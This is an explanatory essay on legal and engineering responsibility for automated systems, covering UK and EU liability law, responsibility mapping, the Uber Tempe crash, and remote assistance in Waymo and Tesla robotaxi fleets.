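A company could sell a car as self-driving and then try to blame the driver for trusting it. The Act addresses this by letting the government reserve words for authorised vehicles. The offence of using those words to market other vehicles had no effect until ministers specified some (Morgan Lewis, *New restrictions on advertising self driving vehicles in the UK*, 2026). They did so in regulations laid before Parliament on 7 July 2026, which take effect on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*).

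The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) lists eight protected terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Other grammatical forms of these terms are also protected. A company may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because "automated" and "autonomous" are reserved only as descriptions of a whole vehicle or its overall driving ability. The maximum penalty for misusing a protected term is two years in prison.

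The government decided not to reserve "robotaxi" or "AI driver", and will instead deal with these terms under a broader offence of marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. That offence was also not yet in force in June. It may be more useful than the rules on reserved words, because it covers the promotion of services, whereas those rules apply to the promotion or supply of vehicles and equipment. Popa reports that Wayve described the London service as the UK's first "autonomous" ride-hailing service. It is unclear whether the regulations would stop a company from describing a taxi ride that way.

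Regulators' objections may already be changing product names in Europe. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that Tesla has renamed its "Full Self-Driving" system "Tesla Assisted Driving" there. The German transport minister had called the old name misleading, and Salisbury thinks Tesla wants votes for approval across the EU. A more accurate name should help buyers understand what they are responsible for. It may do less to keep them attentive on the road, since some drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment crashed after being told the system's limits.

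### The EU's liability for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The road worker would therefore not need to find the engineer who made the mistake. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts will consider, among other things, whether the product keeps learning after release and what its updates do.

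Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product however the customer receives it, including as a cloud service. Exceptions include bare source code and free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such free software into a commercial product may still be liable for it. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

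A company that puts its own brand on a product can also be liable, as can an importer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes. A firm that bought ordinary cars, fitted them with its own self-driving system and sold them could therefore be liable as if it had built the cars. Distributors and online platforms are liable in narrower circumstances.

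The biggest change for automated systems is to the defence that a defect arose after the manufacturer put the product on the market. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this defence will no longer work if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a company sells a car in 2027 that handles roadworks well, and an update in 2029 makes it misread cones. The company would be liable even though the car was sound when sold. It would also be liable if roadworks changed and it never sent an update the car needed to stay safe.

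According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, a manufacturer is in control of a product if it can supply updates, directly or through somebody else. The European Commission's original proposal, as given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), defined control more narrowly, as a manufacturer authorising someone else's components, updates or modifications. The broader definition in the final version fits the argument that whoever can fix a fault should answer for it.

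The rules are less clear about the remote assistant. A "related service" is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The link that carries her answers may well qualify, but a court would have to decide whether her mistake is a defect in a digital service or a person's error. If it is a person's error, the road worker might have to bring an ordinary negligence claim against the assistant's employer and prove carelessness.

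The rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. They normally have three years to claim after learning of the damage, and the right to claim ends after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

The directive requires member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. In late October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described progress as uneven, with Germany well advanced and Spain at an early stage. The delay matters to injured people because a directive generally creates no duties for private companies until it is written into national law. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after the deadline,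 so the old and new rules will operate side by side for about ten years.

Britain has no equivalent yet. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's own strict liability rules. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### Dividing the duties, and citing the manufacturer

The EU's AI Act assigns responsibilities to both the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. For high-risk systems, the provider must document and test the system, design it for human oversight under Article 14, and monitor how it performs after sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs. If the deployer finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. A deployer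 that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

This division matches what each organisation can control. A software company cannot know that a hospital has assigned one nurse to check three hundred alerts a day, and the hospital cannot retrain the software. But the division also lets each blame the other. The hospital can complain that the instructions were unclear, and the company can reply that the hospital's staff did not follow them.

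The AI Act is also mainly about duties to regulators. Compensation depends on other laws, such as the revised product liability rules, which treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer but do not make a company liable simply for using one. The product liability rules also don't cover some harms that high-risk systems can cause. For example, a person whom recruitment software wrongly rejects misses out on a job, but has no injury, damaged property or lost data to claim for.

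California has taken a more direct approach to minor offences. An ordinary traffic ticket goes to a driver, so it is awkward to use when the driving seat is empty. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024, AB 1777, has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars. The notice is not a fine, so its effect depends on what the department does with it.

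The department can restrict a company's whole fleet, which a ticket to an individual could not do. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways after several incidents, including one on 5 November in which three cars drove into a construction zone, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. Waymo also suspended its freeway rides elsewhere in the United States.

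### If the company blames its suppliers

A driverless taxi contains cameras, chips and software from many firms, and critics of holding the company responsible expect an injured person to wait years while those firms blame one another. British and EU law both offer a reasonable way to compensate the victim without waiting for the firms to settle their dispute. Under a British law of 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under the EU's revised rules, the maker of the whole product and the maker of a defective component can both be liable, so the victim can claim from whichever is easier to find.

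The objection is stronger in criminal law. Britain's main offence of giving the government false safety information applies to the self-driving entity and the operator, or to companies seeking those roles. They have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. So an entity that honestly passed on a supplier's false test results might be acquitted, and the offence does not cover the supplier, which is neither entity nor operator. Naming one company ensures that someone must keep the vehicle safe, but it can leave the people who caused the problem unpunished.

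### If users grow careless

People may take less care if someone else will answer for the result. An owner might ignore a dirty sensor or sleep through a transition demand. The British scheme partly addresses this by keeping the user-in-charge responsible for her own fitness to drive, for an obviously dangerous vehicle and for what happens after the transition period. The company answers for the driving only while she is using the system as authorised.

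The experiments also give some reason to doubt that blame keeps drivers alert. The drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' study were supposed to supervise the car. If drivers lapse even when they plainly have a duty to intervene, removing that duty may reduce their attention less than the objection assumes. None of these studies compared drivers with and without legal immunity, so the size of the effect is unknown. Maintenance may be different, because cleaning a sensor takes no sustained attention, and an owner who expects to pay for neglect has a good reason to do it.

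### If the company pays without explaining

Liability without fault makes it easier for victims to win, partly because nobody has to prove who did what wrong. The EU's revised rules also let courts presume in some cases that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, for instance when a company fails to disclose evidence. This is fair to a claimant who cannot inspect the software. But a company could lose or settle such a case without anyone outside it learning why the taxi drove past the cones.

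Defenders of strict liability reply that a company that pays for every injury has a reason to find the cause itself. That is plausible, but the company may still fail to fix the fault. LBC reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because a software problem could lead them into closed freeway construction zones. The three cars entered the construction zone five months later. The fault may have been a different one, but someone outside the company has to be able to check whether it was.

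Britain's Act provides for this separately from liability. It creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes and reduce risk, but who may not determine blame. They could demand data, enter premises and interview witnesses before the police do, and they could report a cause even if readers would infer who was at fault from it. Air accident investigators work in much the same way. However, the Act lets the inspectors investigate incidents but does not require them to, and this part of it was not in force in June 2026 either.

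## The view that responsibility must be mapped across the system's life

An investigator who works backwards from an accident often finds decisions made months or years earlier in several organisations. A group of researchers centred on the University of York argues that no single person or company can answer for all of them. The group wants developers to write down, before anyone gets hurt, who is responsible for what at every stage of a system's life.

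The main reason is that a decision at one stage can pass a risk to someone at a later stage. Suppose the engineers behind the hypothetical taxi cannot get its software to understand every arrangement of cones, so they have it ask a remote assistant about the difficult ones. She now has to handle a problem they couldn't solve, though she had no say in that decision and may not know how often the software goes wrong. If a manager then assigns her more taxis, she has less time for each question. Neither decision injures anyone by itself, but after an injury, her answer is easier to find than the earlier decisions that may have contributed to it.

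Under laws that make a company answerable, an injured road worker knows whom to approach. These laws are less useful inside the company, where somebody still has to work out whether an engineer, a manager or a supplier should have caught the problem. Someone who favours mapping can therefore support the laws and still think them incomplete.

### Three gaps, and how the first feeds the others

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, describe three gaps that open up when machines take over decisions:

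- The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a system to do and what its specification actually tells it to do.
- The responsibility gap is the difference between helping to cause a harm and having enough control and knowledge to deserve blame for it.
- The liability gap leaves injured people to bear their own losses, because the usual legal routes to compensation do not work.

All three have the same causes. The system's surroundings are too varied to describe fully, the software is too complex to predict, and people hand over decisions that used to need human judgment.

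One of Burton and colleagues' examples is AI Clinician, experimental software that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors want it to help cure the patient, but its developers could only specify something narrower. The software uses 48 recorded variables to place each patient in one of 750 states, and it does not use the patient's history. It also cannot account for fluid losses that cannot be recorded electronically. It may therefore recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already has too much.

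Machine learning doesn't solve this, because engineers who train software on examples instead of writing rules then have to show that it has learned what they wanted, which is about as hard. Burton and colleagues describe software that gives an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26% in the next, almost identical frame, where it rates a road sign as more likely.

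The other two gaps follow partly from the first. Suppose the taxi's specification requires it to stop for cones, but one night a crew closes the street with a parked van and a worker waving a torch. The taxi drives on and injures the worker. Nobody at the company intended this, and perhaps nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. If so, the engineers lacked the control and knowledge that moral blame requires, although Burton and colleagues add that negligent ignorance is no excuse. The same facts weaken a negligence claim, because the worker would have to prove that the company was at fault and the harm was foreseeable.

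If a human driver had carelessly made the same mistake, the driver's employer would have been vicariously liable. Vicarious liability requires an employee to have committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. A firm could therefore reduce its legal exposure by replacing employees with software, even if the software were more dangerous. Burton and colleagues propose that the law treat such a system as a person for the sole purpose of making the organisation that uses it liable for its mistakes.

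Legislators have since narrowed the liability gap in some areas. Burton and colleagues had already noted the British law that makes insurers pay the victims of automated vehicles, and the EU's revised product liability rules now cover defects introduced by updates. Neither helps a British patient harmed by hospital software that a doctor reasonably relied on.

The semantic gap is harder to close by law. Engineers can narrow it by restricting where the system operates, adding independent sensors, or having a person supervise, though supervision moves the risk to the supervisor. Burton and colleagues also suggest that engineers, lawyers and others discuss borderline cases during design, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to get around an obstacle. The group would compare its judgments with its moral principles and with what is technically possible, and revise any of them until they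 fit together. The philosopher John Rawls called this reflective equilibrium. These discussions should give the manufacturer more control and foresight, which also makes it fairer to hold the manufacturer responsible for the design. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the process does not cover decisions made after the design phase. The group could also fail to anticipate some situations, such as a worker with a torch.

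### Actor A is responsible for occurrence O

Porter and colleagues express each piece of responsibility in the same form: actor A is responsible for occurrence O. "Responsible" can have any of the four senses adapted from Hart. The actor can be an individual, an institution such as a company or a regulator, or an AI-based system. The occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks one that belongs to an AI-based system. After the taxi injures a worker at the cones, some of the entries might be:

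- The software is causally responsible for driving past the cones.\*
- The assistant is role-responsible for answering the taxi's questions.
- The taxi company is legally liable for failing to train the assistant.

Software cannot be morally or legally responsible, so the scheme rules out any combination that assigns responsibility to it. Whoever draws the map also has to decide whether "deciding to pass the cones" gets an asterisk, a question left open by function allocation.

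For simplicity, Porter and colleagues leave out some actors, such as teams within a company, and treat each institution as a single actor. They also do not show who each responsibility is owed to. A map of the taxi could therefore list every duty of the assistant and the company without including the road worker those duties protect.

### Drawing the map and questioning it

Ryan and colleagues turn these sentences into a diagram and a procedure for checking it. They want a team of specialists to do the work, including people who know the software, the setting, safety engineering and the law. The steps are roughly these:

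1. List the main actors, both those who operate the system and those who develop it.
2. List what happens during operation and the resources that people or software use, such as a warning or a patient's record.
3. Trace each resource back to the development work behind it, and add those tasks and the people who do them.
4. Draw the links. Some show who is responsible for what, and in which sense. Others show that one actor uses another's work, is subordinate to another, or acts in another's place.
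5. Question each occurrence with a list of guidewords, and work out how each possible failure would affect safety and the people who depend on that work.
6. Add or reassign tasks to deal with the problems, then check the new map in the same way.

The guidewords adapt an idea from hazard and operability studies, in which engineers examine a process by asking what would happen if, for example, there were "too much" of a chemical. Ryan and colleagues use seven for responsibilities. Applied to the taxi, they might produce these worries:

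- Insufficient or partial: the assistant checks the gap in the cones but not the rest of the street.
- Misassigned: she has to judge roadworks, but has no training in how crews set them out.
- Overloaded: she has to answer questions from too many taxis at once.
- Duplicated or in conflict: she and the software both decide whether to go, and they disagree.
- Missing: nobody has the job of cleaning the cameras.
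- Early, late or in the wrong order: her answer arrives after the crew has moved the cones.
- Incorrect: she thinks one lane is closed when the whole street is.

An earlier method that Ryan and colleagues adapted also included a check for responsibilities that nobody had communicated to the people who hold them. Their own list has no separate guideword for this, but one would be useful here because the taxi may have this problem. If the software treats the assistant's "yes" as permission and nobody has told her so, she has a duty that she doesn't know about.

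### The collision in Tempe

Ryan and colleagues first apply the method to a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. The facts come mainly from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

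| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed that it was standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Assumed that it was standing still or travelling in the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Assumed at first that it was standing still |
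| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking across the road. Burton and colleagues' example of the pedestrian reclassified as a road sign shows much the same weakness.

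Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within set limits could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

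The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was testing its own product, so these figures are probably optimistic.

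The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer too late to make a difference. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

She had driven the same route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while other companies such as Cruise used two. Uber's self-driving unit also had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager; its head of operations also handled the safety manager's duties.

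The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### What the prosecution left out

According to Ryan and colleagues, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability. In 2023 the safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. No court decided whether Uber had been negligent, and Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed chance to test the law.

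Ryan and colleagues draw one map of what each party was supposed to do and another of what went wrong. In the second, an insufficient safety culture and insufficient risk analysis lead to poor software performance, which leads to a late warning to the operator. The accompanying table lists the operator's inattention and guilty plea, along with four failings by Uber that contributed to the accident, including the disabled braking and weak monitoring of operators. The table lists liability for each of Uber's four failings as "not tested".

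The prosecution dealt with one person's conduct on one night, whereas the maps show how other people's decisions had made her job harder and more important. Uber switched off the Volvo's braking, delayed its own software's braking and removed the second operator. Each decision made safety depend more on her attention. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact, far less time than drivers in the takeover experiments needed to take control.

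The operator is still responsible, because her job was to watch the road without waiting for a warning. Ryan and colleagues mark her as morally accountable too. The NTSB had already published Uber's failings, but their maps show how those failings were connected and record which ones no court had examined. That record has some value, because US law prevents anyone from using an NTSB accident report in a civil claim for damages.

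The guidewords also fit facts that Ryan and colleagues do not discuss. The two braking systems conflicted, and Uber resolved this by disabling one, which left a task missing. A team that had asked about both guidewords before the tests might have noticed that fixing one problem had created another. The head of operations may have been overloaded.

Uber's changes after the crash suggest that the company could have dealt with many of these problems earlier. It put a second operator back in each car, began to monitor operators' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also stopped its software from discarding an object's earlier movement. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, though this is the company's own estimate.

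Ryan and colleagues' moral judgments are less convincing than the connections they map. They hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its inadequate risk analysis. They reason that staff were under great pressure to deliver and felt unable to raise safety concerns, so the poor analysis may not have been voluntary. This could excuse an individual engineer, but it is an odd excuse for Uber, which presumably created much of that pressure. The maps cannot separate managers from engineers, because the public documents name no individuals and Uber appears as a single actor.

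The maps also leave out Herzberg, because she had no task in the system. They omit the city of Tempe too, although the road's median had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, with signs telling pedestrians not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

### A diabetes tool before any harm

The second case is a better test because nothing had gone wrong, whereas a persuasive map of an accident is easy to draw once investigators have explained it. Ryan and colleagues mapped their own diabetes prediction software while it was still in development. Many clinics had built up the training data over the years, and outside suppliers had written the software tools.

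They went through the map with the guidewords and found several tasks that somebody needed to take on. They did not know the quality of the outside tools, and a bug in one of them could affect a prediction years later without anyone noticing, so somebody had to assess the tools. The training data had missing values and might represent some groups of patients poorly, so the developer had to check the data and compensate where possible. The map's box for good practice in developing medical AI had no actor attached to it, because no established guidance existed.

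Ryan and colleagues had proposed that the clinician deal with wrong predictions by talking to the patient, examining the software's explanation and relying on her own expertise. The most useful finding was that these measures, though each is sensible, could together overload her and make consultations longer. A tool meant to help her might increase the risk she carries, partly because of problems other people had introduced.

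Comparing the seven rows in the published extract of the analysis reveals two further weaknesses. Four rows rely on the software's explanations to deal with bad or disputed predictions, but according to the last row, those explanations may add little insight. For instance, a patient's weight might influence the prediction about equally whether the predicted risk is high or low. The extract also recommends giving priority to the clinician's expertise both when the software is wrong and when it is right but she disagrees. She cannot know which situation she is in, so following this advice will sometimes lead her to reject a correct warning.

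Ryan and colleagues do not draw attention to either weakness, but anyone can find them in the table. That is a reason to write responsibilities down, and it also suggests that somebody other than the developers should read the result.

### How a map enters an assurance case

In many industries, engineers have to justify a system's safety with a structured argument, the assurance case. Burton and colleagues and Ryan and colleagues write about safety cases, which are assurance cases concerned with safety. The argument starts from a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the taxi, part of it might look like this:

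- Main claim: the taxi is acceptably safe for carrying passengers in the city centre, in dry weather, at up to 30 miles per hour.
- Smaller claim: it deals safely with road closures.
- Argument: either the software recognises the closure, or the taxi stops and an assistant correctly tells it what to do.
- Evidence: tests of the software on recorded closures, and the number of mistakes that assistants make over a full shift.

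The case also has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, since no amount of testing removes all of it.

The claim about road closures depends on people as well as software. Somebody has to train the assistants, limit their workload and keep the cameras clean. A responsibility map can support a further claim that each of these tasks belongs to someone able to do it, and the guideword analysis is evidence that the team looked for exceptions. If the map shows a task without an owner, the safety argument is incomplete. Burton and colleagues want the case to make explicit where moral and legal responsibility passes between the manufacturer, the operator and the user. They also expect engineers to update the case once the system is in service, since the first version will probably be wrong in places.

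ISO 26262, an international standard for safety in road vehicles, already requires a safety case, but Burton and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that it covered only hazards from malfunctioning parts. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash, so a case limited to malfunctions might have missed most of what went wrong. A broader case for the Tempe tests would have needed a claim that the operator would notice an emergency and respond in time. Uber would have struggled to support that claim because it rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road.

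Ryan and colleagues have not yet built a full assurance case around one of their maps. They describe how the two should fit together and list the combination as future work.

### Whether the method works

So far, the evidence for responsibility mapping comes mostly from the people who invented it. Ryan and colleagues had the NTSB's findings before they mapped the Tempe accident, and they were developing the diabetes software themselves. They point to expert and peer review as partial validation. They also note that they could compare the diabetes map with a real accident if one happened, but that causing one would be unethical. Researchers could instead give the same system to several teams, have only some of them use the guidewords, and compare the problems they found.

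*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, reports early tests of a related tool. It uses a table that shows how far each group, from senior leaders to the people affected, should be involved at each stage of an AI system's life. Outside assessors interview people in these groups and grade both the process of building the system and the result. The team tested this method on software that tags business documents and on a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance.

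The interviews revealed problems that testing the software alone would probably have missed. At the firm with the document tool, leaders had pushed for the project because they wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and nobody had properly consulted the intended users. In the housing project, three successive teams had worked on the tool, and people found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. This supports York's case for recording responsibilities early, because the decision-makers may have left by the time anyone asks. But several people had more than one role, and development often returned to earlier stages, so a neat table of who does what at each stage can mislead.

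Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, which seems right. They ran these trials themselves, on work already done, and did not collect the data and models needed to judge the results. They also interviewed six experts, whom they found largely through their own contacts. The accounting firm PwC sponsors a university centre that helped to fund the work, and accounting firms could profit from a market in AI assurance. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no evidence that they were usable or effective.

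Mapping responsibility also takes a lot of time. The two trials required interviews with 11 people, most likely an hour or two each, before anyone had examined the systems. A map of a driverless taxi would involve far more people, including many at suppliers who might refuse to take part. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can document every decision that affects safety, and propose mapping only the key relationships. That is reasonable, but somebody has to decide in advance which ones those are. Companies may also see little reason to pay for outside scrutiny. A lawyer at a large car company told Kim and colleagues that it was hard to imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

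A company could also use a map mainly to protect itself. Ryan and colleagues list defence after an accident as a possible use. This can be fair for an engineer, since a record that she checked the training data properly may save her from blame for someone else's mistake. But a company could present the same kind of record as proof of diligence while ignoring the problems it had written down. Kim and colleagues also worry that firms will adopt such tools for show, and suggest that publishing assessments regularly might help.

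A detailed map can also help a prosecutor build a case against the company, because it may prove that managers knew about a risk and did nothing. This tempts the company to leave out damaging entries, and the method has no safeguard against that if the same company draws the map, checks it and keeps it private.

The NTSB's recommendations after the Tempe accident addressed part of this problem. When the accident happened, companies in the United States could voluntarily send the federal road-safety regulator an assessment of their own safety. The NTSB wanted to make this compulsory for companies testing automated vehicles on public roads, and it wanted the regulator to evaluate the assessments, including the companies' plans for keeping operators attentive. An evaluator could then ask for evidence behind each entry on a responsibility map. Uber, for example, could not have documented how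 often it checked its recordings of operators.

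## Whether automation removes people or moves them

Driverless taxis are a good test of whether automation removes people from the work or moves them elsewhere, because nobody sits in the driver's seat. In February and March 2026, seven American companies answered questions from Senator Markey about their remote staff. Federal crash reports and filings with California's regulators add detail, some of it less favorable to the companies.

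### Forty-three cars to an assistant

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines, where outside contractors help to supervise them.

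Staffing 70 posts day and night takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week. A conventional fleet with all its taxis on the road would need 3,000 drivers at once. Waymo adds that its assistants are few compared with the mechanics, electricians, cleaners, guards and test drivers who support the cars, but gives no total. Even so, most of the driving work has probably gone to software rather than to remote workers.

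The ratio is a poor guide to an assistant's workload. Waymo sends each request to any available assistant with the right certificate, who then returns to the pool, so no assistant is given 43 cars to watch. Some of the 3,000 cars are parked at any moment, and Waymo's count of 70 includes a team that handles collisions and other serious events. More important, two companies could have the same ratio even if one's cars sent a request for help every mile and the other's sent one a week. Waymo treats its actual staffing ratios as confidential.

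Waymo's other figures do allow a rough upper limit on the time assistants could spend on each trip. Waymo provides over 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If all 70 assistants worked without a pause, each helping one car at a time, they could give each trip an average of about one minute and 45 seconds, so they can't be driving the cars most of the way. But since a typical exchange lasts only seconds, there could be several on every trip or almost none.

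### What an assistant may decide

Waymo's human assistants do tasks that range from checking whether a car is dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before anyone replies. Only the senior team, which is based entirely in the United States, speaks to the police after a collision or arranges towing.

In its letter, Waymo denies that anyone can start driving one of its cars remotely, but it also describes a tool whose use is hard to describe as mere advice. If a car had stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of the senior team could prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it was out of the lane. Nobody had used the tool outside training when Waymo wrote the letter.

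May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, gives its assistants a different kind of authority. They can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the software must also accept it, so either can block it. The company has defined in writing what an assistant's approval means, which the company in the hypothetical taxi example had not done.

Working conditions vary a lot. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, and those who make a mistake lose their certificate until they have retrained. An assistant who wants another look at a confusing road closure has to weigh correctness against speed.

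### When the remote person drives

Tesla's remote staff, all employees in Austin and Palo Alto, can also give advice, change a route or nudge a car a short distance. They may drive the car themselves only as a last resort, and may take control only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. It did not say how many remote staff it has.

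Electrek (2026) reported in July that one of Tesla's cars had crashed in Houston and that Tesla had told the federal road-safety regulator, in a data field of its crash report, that a person was driving the car remotely. The car hit a tree stump and nobody was hurt, according to ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*. The report to the regulator was the first of Tesla's 22 to describe the driver as remote.

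Two earlier crashes of this kind happened in Austin, but the public learned of them only when Tesla released its crash descriptions in May. In July 2025, a car stopped at the roadside and would not continue. The safety monitor on board asked for help, and a remote operator took over, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, causing a minor injury, according to Electrek's copy of the report. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. By late November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted five interventions by remote operators in Tesla's crash reports, though an intervention before a crash did not necessarily cause it.

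The remote operators in these crashes took over where the software could not continue, so they had to drive in awkward places, seeing through cameras and with no feel for the car. Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, they were left with the hard part of the job. The crashes therefore don't show that remote operators drive worse than the software. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the operators' crash rate, because the company does not disclose how often they step in.

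Delay on the link matters more for remote driving than for remote advice. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 8 miles per hour, a car travels about a metre in that time. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that acknowledged remote driving, did not tell the senator how long its delay is.

### The San Francisco blackout

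On 20 December 2025 a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an assistant a request to confirm that the car should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

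Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. At a hearing three weeks earlier, the company had claimed that these numbers were confidential.

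Waymo describes its assistants' answers as advice, but in this episode the cars waited for an answer before they moved. At a dark signal, "yes" therefore worked as permission, which is step 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Waiting was probably safer for any one car, but it became a problem when hundreds of cars did it in the same few streets.

A staffing ratio based on ordinary days offers little protection against this, because one event can cause a whole fleet to send the same request at once. If all 829 cars had requested help at once, the 70 assistants whom Waymo reported two months later would have had about 12 cars each, in addition to the rest of the fleet. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, but the two are hard to separate because Waymo had written the rule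 about requesting confirmation during its early deployment and had not yet adapted it to a fleet of this size.

Some of the work then fell to people whom Waymo does not employ. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the city's fire, police and emergency departments, gives these details:

- Emergency dispatchers, already taking about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One of them was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.
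- A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Firefighters sent to the substation where the blackout began had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews.
- A public transit vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a stopped Waymo.

The city admits that its records serve other purposes and that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Its count is more likely too low than too high, since staff were too busy to write everything down. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city had records of at least four.

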